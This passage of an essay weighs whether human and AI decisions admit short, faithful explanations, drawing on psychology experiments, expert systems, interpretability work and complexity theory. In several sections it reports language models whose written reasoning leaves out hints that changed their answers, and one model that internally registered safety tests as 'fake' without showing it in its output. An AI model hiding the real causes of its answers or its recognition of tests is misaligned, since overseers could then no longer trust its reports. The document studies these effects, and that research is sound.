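An older line of research seems to point the other way. Lewis Goldberg, in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged the same 861 psychiatric patients from their answers to a personality questionnaire. The psychologists saw 11 scores per patient and had to say whether the patient was neurotic or psychotic. Many clinicians regarded this as a matter of seeing patterns, in which the meaning of one score depends on the others. For each psychologist, Goldberg nevertheless fitted a formula that leaves no room for patterns:

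judgement ≈ b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₁₁s₁₁

The s's are the scores, and the b's are fixed weights chosen to imitate that psychologist as closely as possible. When Goldberg compared the formulas' and the psychologists' judgments with the patients' actual diagnoses, the formulas were on average slightly more accurate. A formula applies the psychologist's general policy without the psychologist's day-to-day lapses.

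Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compared this result with similar ones. He also tested formulas that gave every score the same weight, after putting the scores on a common scale and orienting them so that higher scores predicted higher outcomes. The table shows the correlation between the predictions and the true outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

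| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth reviewed five decades of such work, covering 249 tasks, in *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (2008). The correlation between people's judgements and the linear formulas fitted to them averaged about 0.80, so the formulas captured roughly 64 percent of the variation in the judgements.

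If fixed weights reproduce so much of a person's judgement, each fact might seem to have a nearly fixed effect after all. That would be too quick, because a linear formula can fit well even where effects reverse. The best linear formula for the eight possible applicants to the loan network is

score ≈ −0.75 − x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5x₃

The formula's results correlate at 0.72 with the network's actual scores, which isn't far below the average for human judges. Yet for a salaried applicant with a high income, the formula predicts that debts lower her score from 1.25 to 0.25, when they actually raise it from 0 to 2. So a correlation of 0.80 can occur even when context has strong effects. It shows that someone can approximate a judge's verdicts across many cases while ignoring those effects, which may be all that a hospital or university wants.

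Part of the 36 percent that the formulas miss is inconsistency, as when a judge gives the same case different verdicts on different days. Another part may be a real sensitivity to combinations. That sensitivity can't have helped the judges much on these tasks, because the formulas lack it and still did better.

The researchers also decided in advance what the context was. Goldberg's psychologists saw 11 numbers and never met the patient, so nothing outside the list could affect their judgement. Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book started this line of research, gave the standard example of what such a list leaves out. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who hears about the leg will change the forecast, though nobody would have thought to include a broken leg among the formula's inputs.

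### What experts could not put into words

Goldberg extracted his formulas from the psychologists' verdicts rather than asking them to state their own rules, which experts often can't do. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge that people can't put into words *tacit knowledge*, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright. Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of lean, the curvature has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner from falling off. But the rule fits on one line, so a tacit skill can still have a short description. Discher even adapts Polanyi's theory of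 knowledge to defend general moral principles against particularists.

Programmers encountered tacit knowledge in the 1970s and 1980s when they built *expert systems*, which make decisions by applying hundreds of rules of the form "if these facts hold, draw this conclusion". MYCIN, a system at Stanford, had around 500 rules for identifying the bacteria behind serious infections and choosing antibiotics. Programmers interviewed specialists for months to get such rules. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of expert systems research, called this step the field's bottleneck. An expert would offer a textbook rule, add an exception after hearing the rule applied to a real case, and add another after the next case.

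Rules based on interviews with experts could still work well in narrow fields. In a 1979 test on meningitis cases, outside specialists approved 65 percent of MYCIN's treatments, and 42.5 to 62.5 percent of those proposed by each of five Stanford faculty members. A study of soybean diseases shows more directly what interviews miss. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky (1980) got one set of diagnostic rules by interviewing a plant pathologist, and had a computer derive another from several hundred diagnosed plants. On new plants, the interview rules ranked the right disease first about 72 percent of the time, and the computer's rules nearly 98 percent. The computer's rules were also readable, so what the pathologist couldn't say could be put into words, though it took examples to find it.

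Common sense proved much harder. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe how the computer scientist Marvin Minsky had hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would cover it, and how researchers then made little progress for a decade. The brothers suggested that common sense might not consist of facts. A child who plays with water and sand for years may learn what to do in a vast number of particular situations without acquiring any theory of liquids and solids. When researchers tried to write down such a theory, the formulas were so complicated that the brothers doubted any child could have them in mind. This is a reasonable doubt about how children think, but it doesn't rule out a description of their behaviour.

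### Three meanings of "the same way"

Writers who say that human decisions depend on context in the same way as those of networks may mean only that the output varies with context in both. The experiments on gambles support this for people, and tests on masked text support it for language models. But many effects that nobody finds mysterious also vary with context. For example, opening a window cools a room in winter and can heat it in a heatwave.

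They may also mean that *the dependence has the same mathematical form*, so that people are hard to summarise for the same reason networks are. Good predictions can't establish this. Peterson and colleagues predicted the same choices almost equally well with an unrestricted network and with a blend of old economic theories, so we can't tell from the choices alone what kind of calculation a person does. For human judges, a description without interactions captures about 64 percent of the variation on average. For language models, the figures ranged from 38 to 84 percent in the tests by Kang and colleagues. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the overlap gives no reason to think that people's judgements are much simpler or much more complex than those of networks.

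The most demanding meaning of "in the same way" is that *the context comes from the same source*. The Dreyfus brothers saw a deep difference between networks and people in this respect. They were sympathetic to neural networks, which seemed to show that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a theory of the world. But they asked what it means for a network to generalise correctly, which requires treating new inputs "of the same type" in the same way. Any set of examples fits more than one type. The numbers 2, 4, 8 continue with 16 if each number is double the last, and with 14 if the gaps grow by two. Most people find 16 more natural. A network that answered 14 would also have generalised, but differently from most people.

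A designer can rule out unwanted generalisations in advance, but the Dreyfus brothers objected that the network then relies on the designer's good sense, which won't help it in situations the designer didn't foresee. They argued that a network could learn humanlike associations from its own experience only if it shared people's needs, desires and emotions, and had a similar body that could move and be injured. They concluded that people may be "much more holistic than neural nets", because human judgements depend on a body and a whole culture.

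Present-day language models have no such body, yet they continue most sequences, stories and conversations in ways that people find natural. This is evidence against the idea that only a creature like us could generalise as we do. It is weaker evidence against what the brothers wrote, because they made an exception for networks that people teach which associations to make. Language models may have learned from people what people find natural, since they are trained on text by people who have bodies and needs, and then on human ratings of their answers.

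Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared chatbots of the time with human volunteers in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), and found that the chatbots' decisions depended on context in some of the same ways as people's, but not all. Both tended to prefer doing nothing to acting when they faced a moral dilemma, although the tendency was stronger in the models. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question to make "no" mean the opposite choice. The volunteers didn't have this bias. Cheung and colleagues traced the models' biases to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which has no counterpart in how people learn right from wrong. A chatbot and a person can therefore give the same advice for different reasons, and an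 explanation that fits the person may be wrong about the chatbot.

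## What people and models can say about their own reasons

The loan officer readily gave a reason for refusing the applicant. His answer was a *self-report*, which is what a person or a model says when asked why it decided as it did. If people's self-reports are usually faithful, people already have short, faithful accounts of their own decisions, and the argument for inherent unexplainability can't extend to those decisions. If self-reports are usually unfaithful, that doesn't show the decisions are unexplainable, because someone else might still be able to explain them.

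A self-report can sound sensible and still be wrong. To test one, researchers need independent evidence of what caused the decision. They usually introduce an influence on the decision themselves, then check whether the person or model mentions it.

### Stockings and detergents

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known tests of this kind. In one, 52 passers-by in a shop chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it.

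In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. But for some words nobody reported an effect, and for others far more students reported one than the pairs could have influenced.

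People can even get the direction of an influence wrong. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two interviews with a teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the friendly version found his accent and appearance attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said that these features had made them dislike him. Since he had the same face and accent in both versions, their dislike of him must have made them find the features irritating.

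Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their decisions with a theory of what usually leads to such decisions, because they don't observe the process itself. Such a theory would lead people to say they preferred a pair of stockings for its quality, not its place on the table. The theory can be right, so the officer may well be correct that the eight months led him to refuse. But on this view he could only infer this, as a colleague watching him could have.

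Nisbett and Wilson admit they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments can't show how often everyday self-reports are wrong.

### Choice blindness

Another limitation of the detergent experiment is that it reveals an influence only on a group. Some of the students who answered "Tide" would have said it anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be true.

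Researchers showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. Including swaps they mentioned only in a later interview raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. Participants with unlimited time noticed more swaps than those with two or five seconds. Whether the two women looked alike made no overall difference.

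Raters who didn't know which photographs the experimenter had swapped then found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations for swapped faces couldn't have been the original reason, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said he liked the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photograph. Others fitted only the original choice, so participants were evidently still giving some of their original reasons. For example, a participant might praise a woman's smile while holding a picture of someone who looked solemn.

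Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed but were too polite to say so. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which concerns investments and pensions, the effect remains when researchers account for attention and engagement.

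These experiments show that a fluent and confident reason may be false, but not that people's reasons for their real choices are usually false. Someone who picks a face in two seconds may have had no particular reason, and may think she is being asked what is attractive in the picture she is holding. Johansson and colleagues say their experiment supports no conclusion about the mechanism, and they call the idea that made-up reasons are the norm a "radical reading". A loan officer's position is rather different, because she has to compare a file with the bank's rules before deciding.

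### The critics' reply

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that many well-known studies ask people about the wrong thing. In one, by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the one on the far right. Shoppers usually look at the pairs one at a time, from left to right. If they prefer each new pair that is at least as good as the last, they will always end up with the one on the far right, because the pairs are identical. They would then be correct to say that they had judged quality and to deny that they had gone by position. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her. Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence,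 which they would have needed to do to show that the shoppers didn't know how they had decided.

This is a good defence of the shoppers' reasons, but it doesn't make their reports complete. "Better quality" may have been the reason a shopper acted on, but no pair was better than the others, and only the order explains why one of them was chosen. So a self-report can give the right reason and still leave out the cause that determined the choice.

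Experts provide better evidence, because researchers can fit a formula to an expert's decisions, as Goldberg did with the clinical psychologists, and compare its weights with the ones the expert claims to use. For 13 stockbrokers, the fitted and stated weights had a correlation of only 0.34. Newell and Shanks reply that this comparison is unfair because the experts state their weights once, at the end of a long series of judgements, while the formula draws on the whole series. A doctor might also treat body weight and blood pressure as interchangeable signs, relying on one for some patients and the other for the rest. She would rate both as very important, but the formula would give each only a moderate weight.

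Experts do better when they only have to recognise their own approach. In a study by Harries and colleagues that Newell and Shanks describe, family doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts, each showing how much weight one doctor had given to different facts about the patients, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own approach. The doctor's own chart was among the three 48 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

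So the doctors knew something about how they decided, though far from everything. In two similar studies, formulas fitted to people's decisions nearly always predicted their further decisions better than the weights they stated did. Newell and Shanks accept that the fitted formulas capture something people can't communicate, but conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that nobody has shown that an intelligent unconscious exists, but warn against inferring that unconscious influences never occur.

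### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models now write out a series of steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The network produces these steps in the same way as any other text, and they may leave out something that determined the answer, so they may not be a full account of the model's reasons.

Researchers test this in much the same way as Nisbett and Wilson tested their students. They give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the answer to B, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. As Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The chains of thought that left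 out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. How a model had been trained affected acknowledgment more than its size did. Acknowledgment also varied by type of hint: models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency 35.5 percent of the time, and hints that invited them to agree with the user 53.9 percent of the time.

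These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In a separate analysis, Young sorted the same 10,276 cases by three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but final answers may leave it out simply because they are short and focus on the question. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

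Chains of thought can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for pairs of yes-or-no questions that a model answers the same way even though the answers contradict each other. A model might say yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A. If it supports each answer with a different argument, at least one of those arguments probably didn't produce the answer. The problem is less common in models trained to reason at length, but it still occurs.

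But the written steps sometimes do affect the answer. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. The effect on the final answer varied considerably from task to task. Where a mistake in the text changes the answer, the text is part of the cause, like the figures someone writes down during a long multiplication.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

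Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's description of a calculation with the calculation itself. They traced which internal features affect which others when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates that the total is around 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

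When someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This differs from what the model does, probably because it learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, but had to find its own way of predicting the right totals. Like the self-reports of Nisbett and Wilson's students, the model's is a plausible account of how such answers usually come about.

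Other models don't use the school method either. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* finds that three medium-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add two numbers by combining their positions in a way that resembles turning the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten positions, for example, 36 sits at 6, and moving forward 9 positions leads to 5, the last digit of 45.

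A false self-report is poor evidence for premise 3. The method that Lindsey and colleagues found takes three sentences to describe, even though the model described a different one. The stockings experiment also has a short explanation, that people tend to choose the last pair they look at, but none of the shoppers gave it.

### Planting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests whether models can ever report their own internal states correctly by planting concepts in a model's activations. Lindsey started with 50 random words. For each one, he recorded the activations when he asked the model about that word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. He then told the model that he might plant a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

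When a concept was planted at the most effective strength and location, Claude Opus 4.1 reported it and named it correctly in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never claimed to detect one. Planting a concept didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated yes-or-no questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the reports. The model also reported the concept before it had affected what the model wrote, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

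These successes are narrow. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 out of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. He also warns that the model may make up details, such as that a thought feels "overly intense". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large public models. The models could often report that something was wrong but not what it was, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

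Training seems to help models report planted concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, find that models detect these concepts best after the extra training that turns them into assistants. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model, with 7 billion weights, that was trained to report planted concepts and could then name some that had not come up in training, including a volcano. But explaining a decision is much harder than naming a planted concept, because it also requires knowing how the concept affected the decision.

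Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the trick with the photographs. He gave the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say "bread", it usually said no. When he also added the concept of bread to the activations from just before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented an explanation for it. The explanation was false, but the experiment shows that the model's reply depended on a record of its earlier state, which a faithful self-report needs.

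### The J-space

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed an answer to the question of which internal states a model can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for finding activations that dispose a model to say a particular word, either immediately or later. The researchers make a tiny change to the activations at one layer and calculate how the activations at the last layer would change as a result. They average this effect over a thousand texts:

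J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the list of activations at the layer for one input, and J is the table of averaged effects. "Norm" rescales the result, W converts it into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The words with the largest shares describe what the activations prepare the model to output.

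The averaging deals with the problem in premise 1, because it separates the model's general tendency to output "fraud" from how it uses the same activations in one particular text. But an average, like a Shapley value, can hide what happens in a particular case.

Only a few of these word patterns are strongly active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues use the name *J-space* for the set of activations that such small combinations can form. In their experiments, the model used the J-space for reasoning as well as for speech. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluent, grammatical text and recalled simple facts, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning.

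The researchers also tested whether changing what a model is ready to say would change what it does. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations that nobody interrupted, but most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new patterns from the J-space. This is good evidence that the states a model can report help to produce its behaviour. If those states only reflected decisions made elsewhere, removing them should have made little difference.

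A model's self-reports can be partly accurate, but the J-space limits what they can include. Most of the model's features lie outside it, so the model cannot put them into words. The output also doesn't always mention what is in the J-space. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active there, but the output gave no sign that the model had identified the situation as a test.

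The tool looks for single words or fragments of words, but many concepts need several words. Its results are also mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that the research changed while they were discussing it with Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. Results for public models are now available online, so others can examine the method themselves.

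### Checking a report

People and models both give fluent reasons that leave things out, and sometimes false ones, but someone else can check a model's reasons more easily. Young switched off the randomness in each model's output and could compare its answers to the same question with and without the hint. This showed fairly directly whether the hint had changed each answer. In the detergent experiment, the students couldn't reliably say whether the word pairs had affected them, and the experimenters couldn't make them forget the pairs and try again.

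Researchers can also record every activation of a model and alter one to see what changes. Nobody can do this with a person's brain, although scanners and electrodes give a partial record. Researchers still have to interpret a complete record, and companies often don't give outsiders access to their models' activations.

Suppose an auditor doubts the reason that both banks gave the applicant. At the first bank, the auditor can change eight months to eight years, leave the other three numbers alone, and run the network again. If it still refuses the loan, the printed reason was at best incomplete. The same test wouldn't work as well on the second bank's officer, who would recognise the file. The auditor could send versions with different job histories to many officers who haven't seen it, but that would show how officers tend to decide rather than why this one refused the loan.

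## Whether a whole network has a compact account

An auditor can test the reason for one refusal by changing a number and running the network again. But a regulator who wants to know how the bank's network treats every possible applicant needs an account of the whole network. According to Premise 3, no such account is both faithful and much shorter than the network.

Testing this requires a measure of length that doesn't depend on how someone words the account. The usual choice is *description length*, also known as Kolmogorov complexity:

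K(f) = the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f(x) for every input x

A string of a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 has a very short description, because a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The choice of programming language makes little difference to these lengths, because a translator of fixed length can turn programs in one language into programs in another.

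However, no general method can calculate K. Finding a short program for a network proves that its description length is at most the length of that program, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, so the claim that a particular network has no short description is usually a conjecture.

### Counting the possible functions

Most functions have no short description. Suppose a bank asks 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers, and a lending policy assigns a yes or no to each. There are therefore 2^1,048,576 possible policies, a number with over 315,000 digits. Fewer than 2^1,001 descriptions are 1,000 bits long or shorter, and each describes at most one policy, so almost every policy needs a longer one. Descriptions at least 20 bits shorter than a full table of the policy's decisions still cover fewer than one policy in 500,000.

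But nearly all of these policies look like the results of coin tosses, unlike the policies of trained networks. Suppose the bank's network had 20 yes-or-no inputs instead of four. It would have 592 weights and 33 offsets, which take up 20,000 bits when stored as 32-bit numbers. The full table for the same policy takes up 1,048,576 bits. So every policy this network could learn is among the tiny minority that can be described in far fewer bits than the table. A network also couldn't learn a coin-toss policy from examples, because the decisions about past applicants would contain no information about the decision for the next one.

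The comparison in premise 3 is between an account and the network, not the table, so there may be no way to shorten the 20,000 bits. Counting doesn't settle whether there is. Most strings of 20,000 bits can't be shortened, but many different strings give the same policy. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the output. Training also doesn't choose the string at random.

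### How much a trained network holds

Experiments can measure how much information the weights store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure memorisation as the number of bits that having the model saves when storing a text. They trained small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, adding strings until the amount memorised stopped growing. The limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in the weights stored nothing about the strings.

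Other estimates are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models stored 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.78 bits per weight in an experiment with random labels.

These results suggest that a network's file is several times longer than it needs to be, but they also set a minimum length for describing networks that have memorised random data. If a network holds a million random bits, it can't have a description much shorter than a million bits, because that would also be a short description of the random bits. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 1.75 gigabytes, as much as the plain text of well over a thousand books. It is less clear how much of this capacity a chatbot fills with details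 that can't be shortened. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise it until they are full, then replace some of the details with reusable patterns.

Engineers also shrink networks by removing weights (*pruning*) or storing each weight with fewer bits (*quantisation*). In *Deep Compression* (2015), Song Han, Huizi Mao and William Dally used both to reduce the image classifier AlexNet from 240 megabytes to 6.9 without making it less accurate. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that nobody could readily shrink classifiers for the same collection of photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which would fill 200 pages at 500 to a page. They stress that the smaller networks were no easier to understand. A compressed network may also match the original's accuracy but make different mistakes, so it may not describe the original exactly.

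There is also some evidence that networks favour simple functions. The researchers behind *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) set a network's weights at random many times and recorded which function resulted. They argue that the probability P(f) of getting a function f obeys a limit of this form, where a and b are constants:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

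Each extra bit of description length lowers the limit by the same factor. If all policies for the 20 questions were equally likely, "refuse everyone" would come up once in 2^1,048,576 tries. With random weights it comes up far more often, because a sufficiently negative offset in the output unit is enough to produce it. Because nobody can calculate K, the researchers used a measure from file compression, and found no function that was both complex and probable.

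This shows less about trained networks than the title suggests. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out that the limit implies any strong bias should favour simple functions, but doesn't explain why networks are biased. A network biased towards simple functions also still has to fit its training data. If the data are complicated, even the simplest function that fits them will have a long description.

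### What the complexity gap theorem proves

Rao treats an explanation of a network f as another function, g, that takes the same inputs and imitates f. His *complexity gap theorem* is that if the description length of g, K(g), is smaller than K(f) by more than a certain constant, g and f differ on at least one input.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of K(f) as the length of the shortest program that does exactly what f does. If g and f never differed, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. The theorem therefore can't show that K(f) is large for any real network. If a network's file is ten times longer than its shortest program, an explanation a tenth as long as the file could be exactly right.

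The theorem also guarantees only that a shorter explanation will differ from the network on at least one input. Suppose a bank follows a rule that takes 200 bits to write down, except for 50 applicants whom it treats differently without any pattern. Listing the exceptions takes about 1,000 more bits, at 20 bits each, so the rule alone is much shorter than the full policy, yet it matches the policy for about 99.995 percent of possible applicants. When the output is a number, such as a chance of repayment, the difference may also be tiny, since an explanation that gives 0.4100001 where the network gives 0.41 counts as different.

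Rao makes a stronger claim about random yes-or-no functions, that even explanations nearly as long as the full table are almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right as stated, because an explanation that stores three quarters of the table and guesses the rest would be wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. His method does work for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length, so short explanations of random functions are poor. This result, too, applies only to random functions.

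He also concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. This would require errors to become serious as models become more complex, but the limit he relies on is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which doesn't grow with complexity. For a yes-or-no decision, this limit implies that an explanation will be completely wrong somewhere, but not that it will be wrong often.

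Some of Rao's other results are more encouraging. If inputs have 1,000 measurements but vary in only about ten ways, the length of a good explanation depends on those ten, not the 1,000. He also argues that explaining how a network behaves near one input can take far less space than explaining the whole network. His proof is sound for a small enough neighbourhood, where a single value such as "about 0.41" is accurate for everyone. For larger neighbourhoods he uses many such values but doesn't count the bits needed to store them. In either case, "people like you score about 0.41" wouldn't explain the applicant's score.

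### Short learning rules and long results

How often a short account goes wrong depends on the task. Lillicrap and Kording note that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player can avoid losing by following three rules. They suspect that the rules for playing Go well have a heavy tail, which means that the rules left out of any short book would still matter a great deal.

They expect networks with humanlike abilities to be even harder to compress than Go programs, because so much of what people know is separate facts. They give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by clowns, and are red in a famous song. Nobody could work out the colour in the song from the other facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a language model would need about 1,000 billion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata,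 a large public database.

This is a better argument for premise 3 than the theorems are, at least for large language models. A complete account of such a model would have to include everything it has memorised. But a long account isn't necessarily hard to understand. A telephone directory, for example, has no short version, yet anyone can explain how it works in a sentence. If researchers could separate what a model has memorised from how it uses that material, the explanation of how it uses it might be much shorter. Superposition makes this separation difficult, since the same units and weights serve many purposes.

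Lillicrap and Kording contrast a network's trained weights with its *learning rule*, the procedure that sets them. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights that nobody understands in the same way. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists should study how brains learn instead of trying to describe what a particular brain has learned.

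A learning rule can be part of a short description of the trained network, because anyone with the training program, the data and the starting values could repeat the training and get the same weights. For most language models, though, this description would be longer than the network itself, because the data take up more space. Morris and colleagues mention a model whose 8 billion weights take up about 32 gigabytes, while its training text takes up about 7,000. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, learned only by playing against itself, so its data come from the rules of the game. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that both the rules and the learning procedure are simple to describe, although the resulting network is large. AlphaZero's description length is therefore tiny, as long as the random choices in training also came from a short program.

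So if "account" meant only "description", premise 3 would be false for AlphaZero. But no one could use the short program to explain a particular move without repeating the training, which would produce the large network again. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information for observers with limited computing power. They illustrate the need for it with Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict everything by applying the rules, but any other observer does better by learning to recognise the shapes that emerge and how they move. A useful account can therefore be longer than the shortest program.

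Knowing the learning rule doesn't explain the refused loan either. "The bank adjusted the weights to reduce errors on past loans" is true, but it would be just as true if the network had approved the applicant. An engineer could use the rule to explain why the network's estimates are usually accurate, or retrain the network without one branch's loans to see whether those loans made it more likely to refuse people in new jobs. That would explain how the bank came to have this policy, but the applicant would still need to know what the policy is.

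### A complete copy or an inaccurate summary

Yampolskiy presents the case for unexplainability as a dilemma, using the example of a mortgage lender whose network uses 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that includes all 100 facts and every weight is just a copy of the network and teaches nobody anything. If the explanation names only the one or two most important facts, it is inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

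There are other options between these two. The one-line formula for the three-input loan network is exact and leaves nothing out, yet it doesn't copy the network's units and weights. A short statement can also be accurate but incomplete. "With eight years in the job, you would have got the loan" may be exactly true, though it omits the other 99 facts. Yampolskiy's dilemma holds only if an explanation has to be complete, which is premise 5.

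Yampolskiy uses the counting argument to rule out shorter exact descriptions. No method can shorten every string, so some decisions can't be compressed. This shows that such decisions are possible, but not that networks make them. He also considers an AI that restricts itself to decisions it can explain, and objects that it would sometimes have to pass over the best one. This may well be true of the superintelligent systems he has in mind. He accepts that programs for simple tasks such as tic-tac-toe are explainable. His conclusion covers only "certain decisions", so it is weaker than premise 3.

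### The proof from expert systems

Cheng argues that no complete set of readable rules could match a language model. The proof has six steps:

1. Assume that someone can fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History shows that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
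5. So the rules can't cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the assumption.

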